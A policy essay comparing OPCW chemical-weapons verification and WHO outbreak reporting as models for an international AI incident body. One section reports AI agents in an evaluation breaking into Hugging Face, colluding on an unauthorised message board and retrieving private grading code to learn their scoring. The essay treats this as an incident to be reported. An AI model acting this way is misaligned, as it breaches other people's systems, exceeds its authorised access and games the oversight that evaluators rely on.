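The fact-finding mission could establish that an attack had taken place but not who was responsible. In August 2015, the Security Council therefore created a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN to identify the attackers. The investigation blamed the Syrian armed forces for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others. The Security Council extended the investigation's mandate once, but Russia vetoed further extensions, and it ended in November 2017 with several important cases unexamined.

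The Executive Council was also divided over the April 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia and Iran proposed a decision that questioned the investigation of the attack, while the United States, Colombia, Estonia and Saudi Arabia proposed one that blamed the Syrian government. The Council could not agree on either.

Governments that wanted the investigations to continue turned to the Conference of all members, where no state has a veto. A third of its members asked for a special session, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). On 27 June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and the director-general, Fernando Arias, created an Investigation and Identification Team to do it.

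Some members objected that the decision in effect amended the treaty, when a single opposing vote could have blocked a formal amendment. Trapp considers the decision legally binding, but the dispute continued in arguments over the budget.

The new team found that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine. In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks, and Syria did not comply. In April 2021, the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, sit on the Executive Council and hold office. No member had lost these rights before, and the suspension came four years after the Khan Shaykhun attack.

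### What the inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the country to OPCW inspectors. By June 2026, the government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW suspected about 100 sites beyond the 26 that Assad's government had declared.

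In May 2026, the inspectors found a large hidden stock, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* reports more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing it. The inspectors also found hexamine, a stabiliser that had helped investigators connect the Syrian army to earlier attacks. Abdulghany calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. Syria's representative to the OPCW told The National (2026) that the country is investigating suspects, including several former major generals, and that at least four of the suspects were already under Western sanctions.

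On 9 July 2026, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), a report for Syria's state news agency. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had verified as destroyed since 2014. On 24 November, Director-General Dallafior told the Conference that inspectors had identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons early that month, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

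Syria's chemical weapons inventory may never be complete. Flatoff (2026) reported in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Syria's representative, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect a declaration that is "100-percent accurate". He said Israeli air strikes had made the search harder. Israel bombed known chemical weapons stocks after Assad fell, and in March 2026 the inspectors had to leave the country temporarily because American and Israeli forces were at war with Iran.

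### Russia

In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury. Britain treated the case as a crime and asked the OPCW only for technical help, mainly to confirm which poison was used. The OPCW did so, and Britain itself blamed Russia. British officials also hinted that Russia had left part of its old weapons programme undeclared, but Trapp notes that they never formally raised this at the OPCW as a treaty violation. Two years later, at Germany's request, the OPCW confirmed that another Novichok-type agent had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denied responsibility for both poisonings.

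The OPCW has played a similar role in Ukraine, which accuses Russia of systematically using banned chemicals in the war. In November 2024, the OPCW reported that its laboratories had found CS, a riot-control gas that the treaty bans as a method of warfare, in samples from the Ukrainian front line. It did not say who had used the gas. Russia's deputy representative, Azar Dzhioev, says the accusers have falsified facts, according to Life.ru's *Россия обвинила ряд стран в фальсификации фактов в ОЗХО* (2026). His superior, Vladimir Tarabrin, accuses Ukraine's backers of concealing Ukraine's use of toxic chemicals, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：基辅的赞助者正试图掩盖乌方对俄罗斯人使用化学制剂的事实* (2026).

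The team that names attackers cannot settle this dispute, because its mandate covers only Syria. Arias told members in November 2025 that giving the team power over every country had been "out of the question" in 2018. Members would have to vote for each new investigation of this kind. A state can ask the secretariat for experts to support its own investigation, but the state draws the conclusion, and the accused can dismiss that conclusion as partisan.

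Russia has nonetheless lost standing in the organisation. On 24 November 2026, it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, receiving 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news report *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*. Tarabrin complained that states with common military interests would hold more than a third of the seats, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026). If he is right, they have at least 14 of the 41 seats, just enough to block any proposal, which needs 28 votes. Russia is still a member and votes in the Conference.

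### Detecting, attributing and punishing

The OPCW is strongest at detection. Its laboratories can identify a poison even when governments agree on little else. But its inspectors can enter a country only if the host cooperates or a member is willing to make a formal request. In Syria, inspectors saw enough to doubt the government's declaration, but they lacked the access to find the hidden weapons until the government changed.

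Attribution, an official finding of who was responsible, requires a political decision by the OPCW's members. Once they had authorised it in the Syrian case, the OPCW could investigate by itself, but it has no standing power to name attackers elsewhere. Even with authorisation, its investigators only establish facts. The Executive Council decides whether those facts amount to a violation, and its members may vote according to their alliances.

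The OPCW is weakest at punishing violations. The Conference can suspend a member's rights, recommend that other states take collective measures, and refer a grave case to the UN. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members or authorise force, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a decision.

Syria's case could suggest that an organisation like the OPCW fails whenever the violator is powerful or has a powerful ally. Syria lied in its declaration, gassed civilians while it was a member, and lost its vote only after years of attacks. Russia protected it at the UN. Rebels, not inspectors, then removed the government that had hidden the weapons. The OPCW's findings do not even persuade everyone of the facts. In June 2026, Russia's representative told the Security Council that the organisation had "long ago compromised itself".

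The main counterargument is that the 2013 agreement led to the destruction of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that would otherwise have stayed in a country where the government and many armed groups were fighting for territory. This did not end chemical warfare, because a government that has given up its sarin can still use industrial chlorine, as the online course nonproliferation-elearning.eu points out. But chlorine is far less lethal, and Syria had much less sarin left to use. The investigations also produced a detailed record of what was missing, which gave inspectors a starting point once they could search freely.

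The effect of public findings is harder to show. They supported the suspension of Syria's rights, but there is no clear sign that they prevented an attack. Syria's case therefore supports the limited claim that the OPCW reduced the means available to violators and increased the consequences for them, but could not stop violations.

Powerful states have sometimes faced supervision. Russia and the United States both missed the treaty's final deadline of 29 April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles. Members expected the delay and spent more than a year negotiating a response. They imposed no penalty but required both countries to set completion dates, report regularly and receive visits from the Executive Council. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Trapp describes this as a way to restore compliance without driving the late states away. It worked because both governments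 still intended to finish, so it is a poor guide to dealing with a government that has decided to cheat.

### Frontier AI and the veto

Frontier AI companies are concentrated in the United States and China, which both have vetoes on the Security Council. Russia used its veto to protect Syria, an ally, but a state accused of breaking AI rules could well be able to veto action against itself. An agency that relied on the Council for enforcement would therefore have no final sanction against either country. China is also wary of investigators who name those responsible. In June 2026, its representative told the Security Council that some of the OPCW's accountability mechanisms had exceeded their mandates, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026).

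An AI treaty could keep the veto from blocking inspections by copying the challenge procedure, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The procedure's weakness is that a government has to request the inspection. The governments best able to detect a secret AI training run would often be rivals of the accused, and they might hesitate to ask because they have intelligence sources to protect and laboratories of their own that could be inspected in return. This is a good reason to consider triggers that don't require an accusation, which some AI proposals include.

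The time limits and search rules would also need rewriting. A five-day delay would give a data centre's operator as much time to hide a training run as the notice for a routine visit does. Watching lorries would not help, because someone could send the model out over a cable, or an employee could carry it out on a drive in a pocket, which inspectors may not search. An AI agency would have to preserve logs and monitor network traffic from the moment it gave notice. Managed access could also no longer allow the host to log off its computers, because the inspectors would need to examine them.

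Designers of an AI body could avoid the OPCW's quarrel over attribution by writing the power to assign blame into the founding treaty. The OPCW's members granted that power after the attacks, when everyone knew which government it would embarrass, so it seemed aimed at Syria and Russia. States might accept a general rule more readily before any accusation, when none of them would know whom it would hurt first, though they might also refuse, as they would have at the OPCW in 2018.

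Members would then have to punish the violator themselves, by restricting its access to chips, cloud services or their markets. These restrictions could hurt a country that depends on foreign suppliers, but would have less effect on the United States or China, which could retaliate. An AI agency might achieve little more against either country than the OPCW has against Russia, which has lost OPCW elections and prestige. A government that expected a decisive advantage from a secret AI project might accept similar losses.

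## How the WHO raises an international health alarm

The WHO's way of learning about outbreaks is less hostile than an OPCW challenge inspection, which depends on one government accusing another. Governments must report dangerous events on their own territory to the WHO, which also follows up on news reports and rumours. The Director-General can then declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) without a vote by member states.

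### Organs and rule-making

The World Health Assembly meets every year and gives each member state one vote. It sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General for a five-year term, renewable once. It also elects 34 states to the Executive Board, each of which sends a person qualified in health. The Board prepares the Assembly's work and nominates the Director-General.

The WHO has its headquarters in Geneva and six regional offices, which cover Africa, the Americas, South-East Asia, Europe, the Eastern Mediterranean and the Western Pacific. Each region's governments select a regional director, whom the Board then appoints. The Director-General therefore has limited control over some of the officials closest to an outbreak.

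The Assembly can make binding rules in two ways. Under Article 19 of the WHO's constitution, it can adopt conventions by a two-thirds vote, but these bind only the states that ratify them. Members have adopted only two, one on tobacco in 2003 and the Pandemic Agreement in 2025. Under Article 21, the Assembly can adopt regulations on a few technical subjects, including quarantine and the naming of diseases. These bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline. South Centre (2025), a policy institute of developing countries, contrasts this with the Pandemic Agreement, which states must ratify to be bound.

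An AI body with an opt-out rule like this one or ICAO's would still need a founding treaty that states had ratified, because a state that doesn't object is bound only if it has already agreed to the rule.

### What a government must report

The WHO's most important regulations are the International Health Regulations. The 1969 version covered six diseases, and by 1981 amendments had cut the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a summary by PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas. Governments that discovered a new disease had no duty under the Regulations to report it. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, WHO members rewrote the Regulations to cover any event that might become an international emergency, whatever its cause.

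Reporting starts with national surveillance. Each state must be able to detect, assess and report dangerous events within five years of joining, though it can get extensions. Clinics and local officials pass unusual illnesses and deaths up to the national government, which keeps a contact point open at all hours to deal with the WHO. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. They ask four questions:

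1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO. Governments must always report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus or a new type of human influenza.

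The government must notify WHO within 24 hours, counted from its own assessment of the event, not from the first case, according to the text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Since the assessment itself can take 48 hours, a government that follows the rules can take three days to notify WHO after a report reaches the capital. If local clinics miss the outbreak, weeks may pass before either period begins. After notifying, the government must keep sending WHO what it knows, such as laboratory results and the number of deaths.

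### Unofficial reports

The WHO may also act on information from the press, doctors or other governments, but it must first ask the government concerned to verify the report. That government has 24 hours to reply and supply whatever information it has. If infected travellers or contaminated goods give other states evidence of a danger abroad, those states must report it within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

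The WHO usually keeps a government's notification confidential from other states at first. It can share the information in certain cases, such as when it has declared an emergency, when it has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally, or when there is evidence that the country cannot contain it. It must consult the government first but does not need its consent. If a government refuses the WHO's offer of help and the risk is large, the WHO should tell other states what it knows. Before the 2024 amendments, the Regulations allowed this but did not call for it.

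The WHO can offer to help with an on-site assessment, but it cannot send investigators into a country uninvited, as the OPCW can through a challenge inspection. The WHO's advantage is that a government can find it hard to hide an outbreak from its own doctors and neighbours.

### From notification to declaration

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The WHO Director-General considers the scientific evidence and consults the government of the country where the event is happening. If the Director-General and the government agree that the event is a PHEIC, the Director-General asks an emergency committee of outside experts which measures to recommend. If they do not agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises whether the event is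 a PHEIC, and the Director-General then decides.

The committee cannot veto a declaration. In July 2022, nine members opposed declaring a PHEIC over mpox and six supported it, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one.

In May 2026, Tedros declared a PHEIC before the committee had met. After four health workers died within four days in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, investigators went to the area, and on 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. Uganda soon found two cases in travellers from Congo. Tedros consulted both governments and made the declaration on 17 May. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with his decision. In a briefing the next day, WHO (2026) said that no Director-General had previously declared a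 PHEIC before convening a committee.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) shows that WHO raised the alarm while much was still uncertain. Laboratories in Congo had confirmed only eight cases, and 246 were suspected. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive and the patients in Uganda had no apparent link to each other, so the outbreak was probably much larger than the reported figures. There was also no approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus.

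After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations on how affected countries should contain the disease and how other countries should prepare. These often include advice against travel bans, and they expire after three months unless renewed. States are free to ignore them. A government whose measures go beyond the recommendations and seriously disrupt international traffic must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can ask the government to reconsider but cannot overrule it.

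States probably let one official decide whether to raise the alarm because the alarm does not compel them to act. At the OPCW, a finding that a member has broken the treaty can lead to penalties, so governments keep that decision for themselves.

### Nine declarations

Directors-General have declared nine PHEICs since the current Regulations took effect in 2007.

| Declared | Emergency | Ended |
|---|---|---|
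| 25 April 2009 | H1N1 influenza | 10 August 2010 |
| 5 May 2014 | International spread of polio | Still in force in late 2025 |
| 8 August 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | 29 March 2016 |
| 1 February 2016 | Birth defects and nerve disorders linked to Zika virus | 18 November 2016 |
| 17 July 2019 | Ebola in eastern Congo | 26 June 2020 |
| 30 January 2020 | COVID-19 | 5 May 2023 |
| 23 July 2022 | Mpox | 11 May 2023 |
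| 14 August 2024 | Mpox, after a new strain spread in Africa | 5 September 2025 |
| 17 May 2026 | Bundibugyo Ebola in Congo and Uganda | Still in force in November 2026 |

Some declarations came very late. The WHO knew of Ebola in Guinea in March 2014, more than four months before it declared the West African epidemic a PHEIC. In the Congolese outbreak that began in August 2018, the emergency committee advised against a declaration three times, and Tedros did not declare a PHEIC until almost a year had passed.

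A fast declaration does not guarantee a good outcome either. The 2026 declaration came two days after laboratory confirmation, but the virus had been circulating undetected for some time. By 18 August, Congo had reported about 5,000 cases, and the emergency committee complained that basic measures such as tracing patients' contacts were still falling short, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By 17 November, there were 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Under the same declaration, neighbouring Uganda, where the authorities found their first cases early and had far less fighting to contend with, had stopped the spread by August.

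### The first month of COVID-19

The WHO took 30 days to go from the first public notice of COVID-19 to a PHEIC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority warns local hospitals about patients with pneumonia of unknown cause |
| 31 December | The authority publishes a notice about 27 cases, which the WHO's office in China finds online |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China to verify the reports |
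| 3 January | China replies, reporting 44 cases |
| 5 January | The WHO publishes its first outbreak notice |
| 11 January | Scientists in China release the genome of the new virus |
| 13 January | Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms publicly that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | The emergency committee meets and divides, and Tedros does not declare a PHEIC |
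| 30 January | The committee meets again and supports a declaration, which Tedros makes the same day |

The WHO learned of the outbreak from a website before China notified it, which shows the value of being able to act on unofficial reports. China then took about two days to answer a WHO request, although the Regulations require governments to answer within one. The committee added another week's delay because several members thought on 23 January that it was too early for a PHEIC. It suggested that the WHO create an intermediate level of alert.

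At the request of WHO members, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed these events in its 2021 report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*. The report concluded that Tedros could have declared a PHEIC at the committee's first meeting, on 22 January. It also found that the declaration had not led most governments to act, and called February 2020 a lost month. The panel recommended that the WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks without governments' approval and send investigators at short notice with guaranteed access.

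The panel's two criticisms call for different remedies. A better procedure might have raised the alarm a week earlier in January, but it would not have helped in February, when governments had already received the alarm and many waited to see what would happen.

### The 2024 amendments

Criticism of the WHO's slow response to COVID-19 prompted members to amend the Regulations, according to Health Policy Watch's *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats Is Based on Inaccuracies*. The United States began the process with proposals in January 2022. Members adopted a much-reduced package on 1 June 2024, and it came into force on 19 September 2025.

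The main change to the alarm is a new top level, the "pandemic emergency". A PHEIC qualifies if it involves a communicable disease and meets four other conditions. The disease must have spread widely to several states, or be at high risk of doing so. It must exceed, or threaten to exceed, what their health systems can handle. It must cause or threaten serious social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid and fair international action involving the whole of government and society. The Director-General has not yet declared a pandemic emergency. The 2026 Ebola epidemic did not meet the definition, so it is classed only as a PHEIC.

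The new level may help governments tell a regional emergency from a global one, but it sits above the PHEIC, and the committee that hesitated in January 2020 had wanted a level below it. Member states rejected a proposal for an earlier alert and left out the guaranteed access that the 2021 panel had recommended. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, still welcomed the amendments and said they could help stop outbreaks earlier if countries fully implemented them, according to Health Policy Watch's *The World Has Won*.

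Members created a committee to support implementation, but it cannot penalise anyone. It was due to first meet on 31 August 2026. According to Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), the committee's draft rules describe its methods as collaboration and learning from peers. In *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, they argue that the draft would leave governments too little oversight of WHO staff.

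Eleven states rejected the amendments. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States had political objections. WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization* later reported that the amended text applied to 184 of 197 parties, and no longer listed Germany among those that had rejected it.

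In *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the US Department of Health and Human Services said that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. The amended regulations do not support this claim, because they define the WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. The previous administration had endorsed the amendments a year earlier (*The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, 2024).

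The episode shows the strength and weakness of an opt-out rule. Most states accepted the amendments by doing nothing, and the amendments took effect a year after the WHO formally notified states of them. But this was more than three and a half years after the first American proposal, because members still had to negotiate the text. The United States, one of the two countries that matter most to frontier AI, then opted out of the amendments, even though it had helped to start the process.

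### Late reports and ignored advice

*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region, 2017–2019* (Impouma et al., 2020) examined 296 outbreaks. Over the three years, countries took less time to detect outbreaks but more time to notify the WHO. The study could not show why, though its results suggest that better surveillance does not by itself produce prompt notification.

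States often ignore the WHO's advice on travel. During the West African Ebola epidemic, the WHO advised against general bans on travel and trade. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2017) found that roughly three in ten countries went beyond the advice or disregarded it, many by refusing entry to foreigners who had recently been in the affected countries.

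Travel bans can discourage countries from reporting outbreaks promptly. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days many countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. A health ministry elsewhere could reasonably conclude that reporting an outbreak quickly would seriously harm its own country.

The WHO's advice may also be wrong in some cases. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (Chinazzi et al., 2020) estimated that closing Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, but cut the number of cases reaching other countries by almost 80 per cent until mid-February. A government that closes its border may therefore gain some time, even though other governments are slower to report outbreaks when they expect closed borders.

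### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation by the evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, most of them apparently to learn how the evaluators scored them. Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

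If states had already adopted AI incident rules modelled on the International Health Regulations, the duty to report would fall on the United States, where OpenAI is based. A federal office would serve as the national contact point, and national law would have to require OpenAI to inform it, because the Regulations place duties on governments, not companies. Officials would then apply the four questions, adapted to AI.

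| Question adapted to AI | Answer for the intrusion |
|---|---|
| Is the actual or potential harm serious? | Arguable. The agents broke into a major platform, but most seem to have wanted information about their own test |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes. Hundreds of supposedly isolated agents worked together |
| Is there a significant risk that the harm, or the same failure, will appear in other countries? | Yes. Developers in many countries use the platform, and other companies run similar agents |
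| Is there a significant risk that governments will restrict the model or service? | Unclear |

Two answers are yes, so the United States would have to notify the international AI body within 24 hours of completing its assessment. Hugging Face could also alert the body directly, as a doctor can alert the WHO, and the body would then ask the American government to verify the report. If the intrusion had affected computers in France, the French government would have to report that as well.

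The head of the AI body might reasonably decide not to declare an emergency, since the attack was apparently over and it is unclear what governments would have needed to do together. The notification would still be useful, because other developers could check whether their agents can communicate in the same way, and evaluators could fix the weakness in their tests.

### Fifteen days, 72 hours and 24 hours

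California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives AI companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from 1 January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The WHO's 24-hour rule applies to a later step than the state deadlines, when a government notifies the international body. If OpenAI had discovered and understood the events of 19 July on the same day, it would have had until 22 July to report under New York's deadline and until 3 August under California's. The health rules allow a government 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 hours to notify. If the federal government had used all of that time, the international body would have heard by 25 July under New York's deadline and by 6 August under California's.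 A 24-hour international rule would therefore achieve little if companies had 15 days to tell their own government.

The state laws also cover different events from the health rules. Most of California's categories of critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The closest match for the intrusion is a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls. But that category excludes tests designed to produce such behaviour, and it requires the model's behaviour to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over each of these conditions. The intrusion would fit the WHO's questions more easily because they require reports of unusual events that might spread, before anyone has shown that the events caused great harm.

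A broad duty would produce many reports. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* puts the number of recorded AI incidents at about 400 in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, though greater public attention may explain part of the rise. Most of these incidents would not concern an international emergency body. The body would need something like the four questions to sort them, and staff to follow up on the ones that matter.

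### Secrecy, speed and the cost of admitting an incident

The health system relies on many people being able to see an outbreak. Patients visit clinics, doctors talk to colleagues, and travellers fall ill in other countries. An AI incident may appear only in a company's internal logs. Outsiders could notice the intrusion into Hugging Face because it had a victim outside OpenAI, but they could not have noticed the agents' activity on OpenAI's own computers.

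This is a serious objection to relying on unofficial reports alone. *International AI Institutions* describes a 2023 proposal for a Global AI Observatory that would include a standardised database of incidents. A database built from public reports would miss any incidents that companies did not disclose. An AI alarm would need a law requiring companies to report incidents, protection for employees who report them when the company does not, and outside evaluators with access to the logs. California's law already protects whistleblowers. METR's investigation shows that outside evaluators can reconstruct such an incident, although METR published its findings the month after the attack.

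AI incidents can also move faster than a committee. Agents can attack a network within hours, and a stolen model can be on computers in several countries before officials answer the four questions. The 2026 Ebola declaration shows that a director-general can act without waiting for a committee, but two days would still be too long to stop an attack in progress. An AI body would need staff on duty at all hours to send technical warnings immediately, under rules members had agreed beforehand. A formal declaration would suit dangers that last for weeks or months, such as the spread of a stolen model or a fault in a system that many countries use.

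Admitting an incident can hurt an AI company as much as reporting an outbreak hurts a country. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Such lawsuits give companies a reason to improve their safeguards, but also a reason to say as little as possible when those safeguards fail. Lawmakers could weaken the incentive to stay quiet by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself, and by barring prosecutors from using a promptly filed report as evidence against the company that made it.

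Governments would have their own reasons not to report incidents. A report about a failure at an American laboratory could reveal to China how advanced the laboratory's systems are and how to attack them. The WHO's practice of keeping notifications confidential at first would help only if the AI body could protect the information, but its staff would include nationals of rival governments. The body could, however, limit the details it requests. To warn other developers about the July intrusion, it would have needed to explain how the agents got out and how they communicated, but it could have left out the model's design and most of its capabilities.

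## How the WHO trades access for benefits, and who pays for it

The International Health Regulations require governments to give the WHO information about an outbreak, but not samples of the virus. Vaccine makers need either a sample or the virus's genetic sequence. Many countries where new diseases appear can supply these but have no vaccine industry and little chance of buying the resulting vaccine in a crisis. The WHO has tried to establish a bargain called access and benefit sharing, in which states share pathogens quickly and companies that use them set aside part of what they produce.

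### Indonesia's refusal and the influenza framework

For decades, national laboratories sent influenza samples to a network coordinated by the WHO, which passed them to vaccine makers and asked for nothing in return. In early 2007 Indonesia, the country with the most deaths from H5N1 bird flu at the time, refused to send any more. Its government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it had no assurance that Indonesians would get any. It argued that the samples belonged to Indonesia and began negotiating with the American manufacturer Baxter to trade them directly for vaccine.

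The refusal was dangerous, because the WHO's laboratories could no longer track how the virus was changing in the country where it was killing the most people. But the complaint was fair. In the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, rich countries that had ordered in advance got most of the early vaccine. The WHO distributed 78 million donated doses to poorer countries, but largely after manufacturers had filled paid orders or governments had found they had bought too much.

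WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. It is not a treaty, and states are only expected to share their viruses. WHO's *Influenza* (2024) explains that the binding part is a set of contracts between the WHO and the companies and institutes that receive virus material from the network. Manufacturers that use the network together pay the WHO $28 million a year, most of which goes to laboratories and planning in countries with weak defences against influenza.

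A vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list of six. It can donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine, or reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO to buy at an affordable price. It can make similar commitments about antiviral drugs, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The percentages apply to production in real time, so the WHO should get its share while the company is still serving other customers.

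A footnote allows the 10 per cent to vary between 5 and 20. Of the first nine vaccine makers to sign, only Novartis promised to donate the full 10 per cent. The others promised between 7.5 and 9 per cent, and most reserved only about 2 per cent for purchase. The WHO was bargaining with a few suppliers over a product that every government would want, so it had to take roughly what they offered.

The total has grown since then. The WHO has signed more than 100 contracts, secured about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production and collected $350 million, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*. Nineteen of the contracts are with manufacturers and cover more than 900 million vaccine doses, according to AMSA International's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026). At two doses per person, that would protect about 450 million people, or one in 18 worldwide.

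In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat* (2026), Anne Huvos calls the framework the "first and only functioning" system of its kind for public health. It has raised money and signed up companies, but it has never had to deliver vaccine in a pandemic, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. Events during COVID-19 give reason to doubt that it would succeed. In 2021 India halted most vaccine exports while its own epidemic was at its worst, and the Serum Institute of India, which has also signed an influenza contract, could not deliver doses it had promised to COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries.

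The framework also has a gap because companies sign contracts when they receive physical virus material, but they can now design some vaccines from a genetic sequence alone. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after scientists in China published the genome, without needing a sample. A company that works this way can use what the network has learned without owing the WHO any vaccine.

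### What the Pandemic Agreement promises

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The agreement would extend the bargain to other diseases, and to genetic sequences as well as samples. Article 12 sets a target ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

Each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, it would aim to make 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease available to the WHO as it produces them. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices. A company making 100 million doses a month would aim to provide 20 million, at least 10 million of them free. The WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need. A fixed share was one of the developing countries' main requests, according to the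 Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025).

| | Influenza framework (2011) | Pandemic Agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic | Pathogens with pandemic potential, which members are still defining |
| Companies bound | Those that receive virus material from the WHO's network | "Participating manufacturers", which members are still defining |
| Share of production | Negotiated with each company; about 11 per cent of vaccine overall | Target of 20 per cent, at least half of it donated |
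| Status in late 2026 | In operation | Not yet open for signature |

The 20 per cent target applies only in a pandemic emergency, the level above a PHEIC, so the 2026 Ebola epidemic would not have triggered it. For a PHEIC, members have agreed only that the rules will include "options" for access to vaccines and treatments.

Much of the rest of the agreement is weaker. The Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, complains that the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments, for example on transferring technology. Dawn reported that the European Union and the main pharmaceutical lobby had argued for flexibility and voluntary measures. Article 22 of the text in "The World and Japan" Database also denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans.

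### The missing annex

Members left the details of access and benefit sharing to an annex, and states cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex. Negotiators had hoped to finish by May 2026, but on 1 May they agreed they needed more time, according to WHO (2026). The Assembly gave them another year, PAHO reports. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without agreement, though the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits. Three more rounds will follow between January and March, and members aim to adopt the annex in May 2027.

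Sixty states must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The WHO's tobacco convention, which needed only 40 ratifications, took effect 21 months after its adoption. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, nine years after COVID-19 began to spread worldwide.

The main dispute is over contracts. Blocs of developing countries want standard, binding contracts that settle what a manufacturer owes before it gets access to a pathogen. The EU opposes them, and its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised the idea as a "transactional approach", according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). Indonesia, now speaking for an alliance of developing countries, replied that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to.

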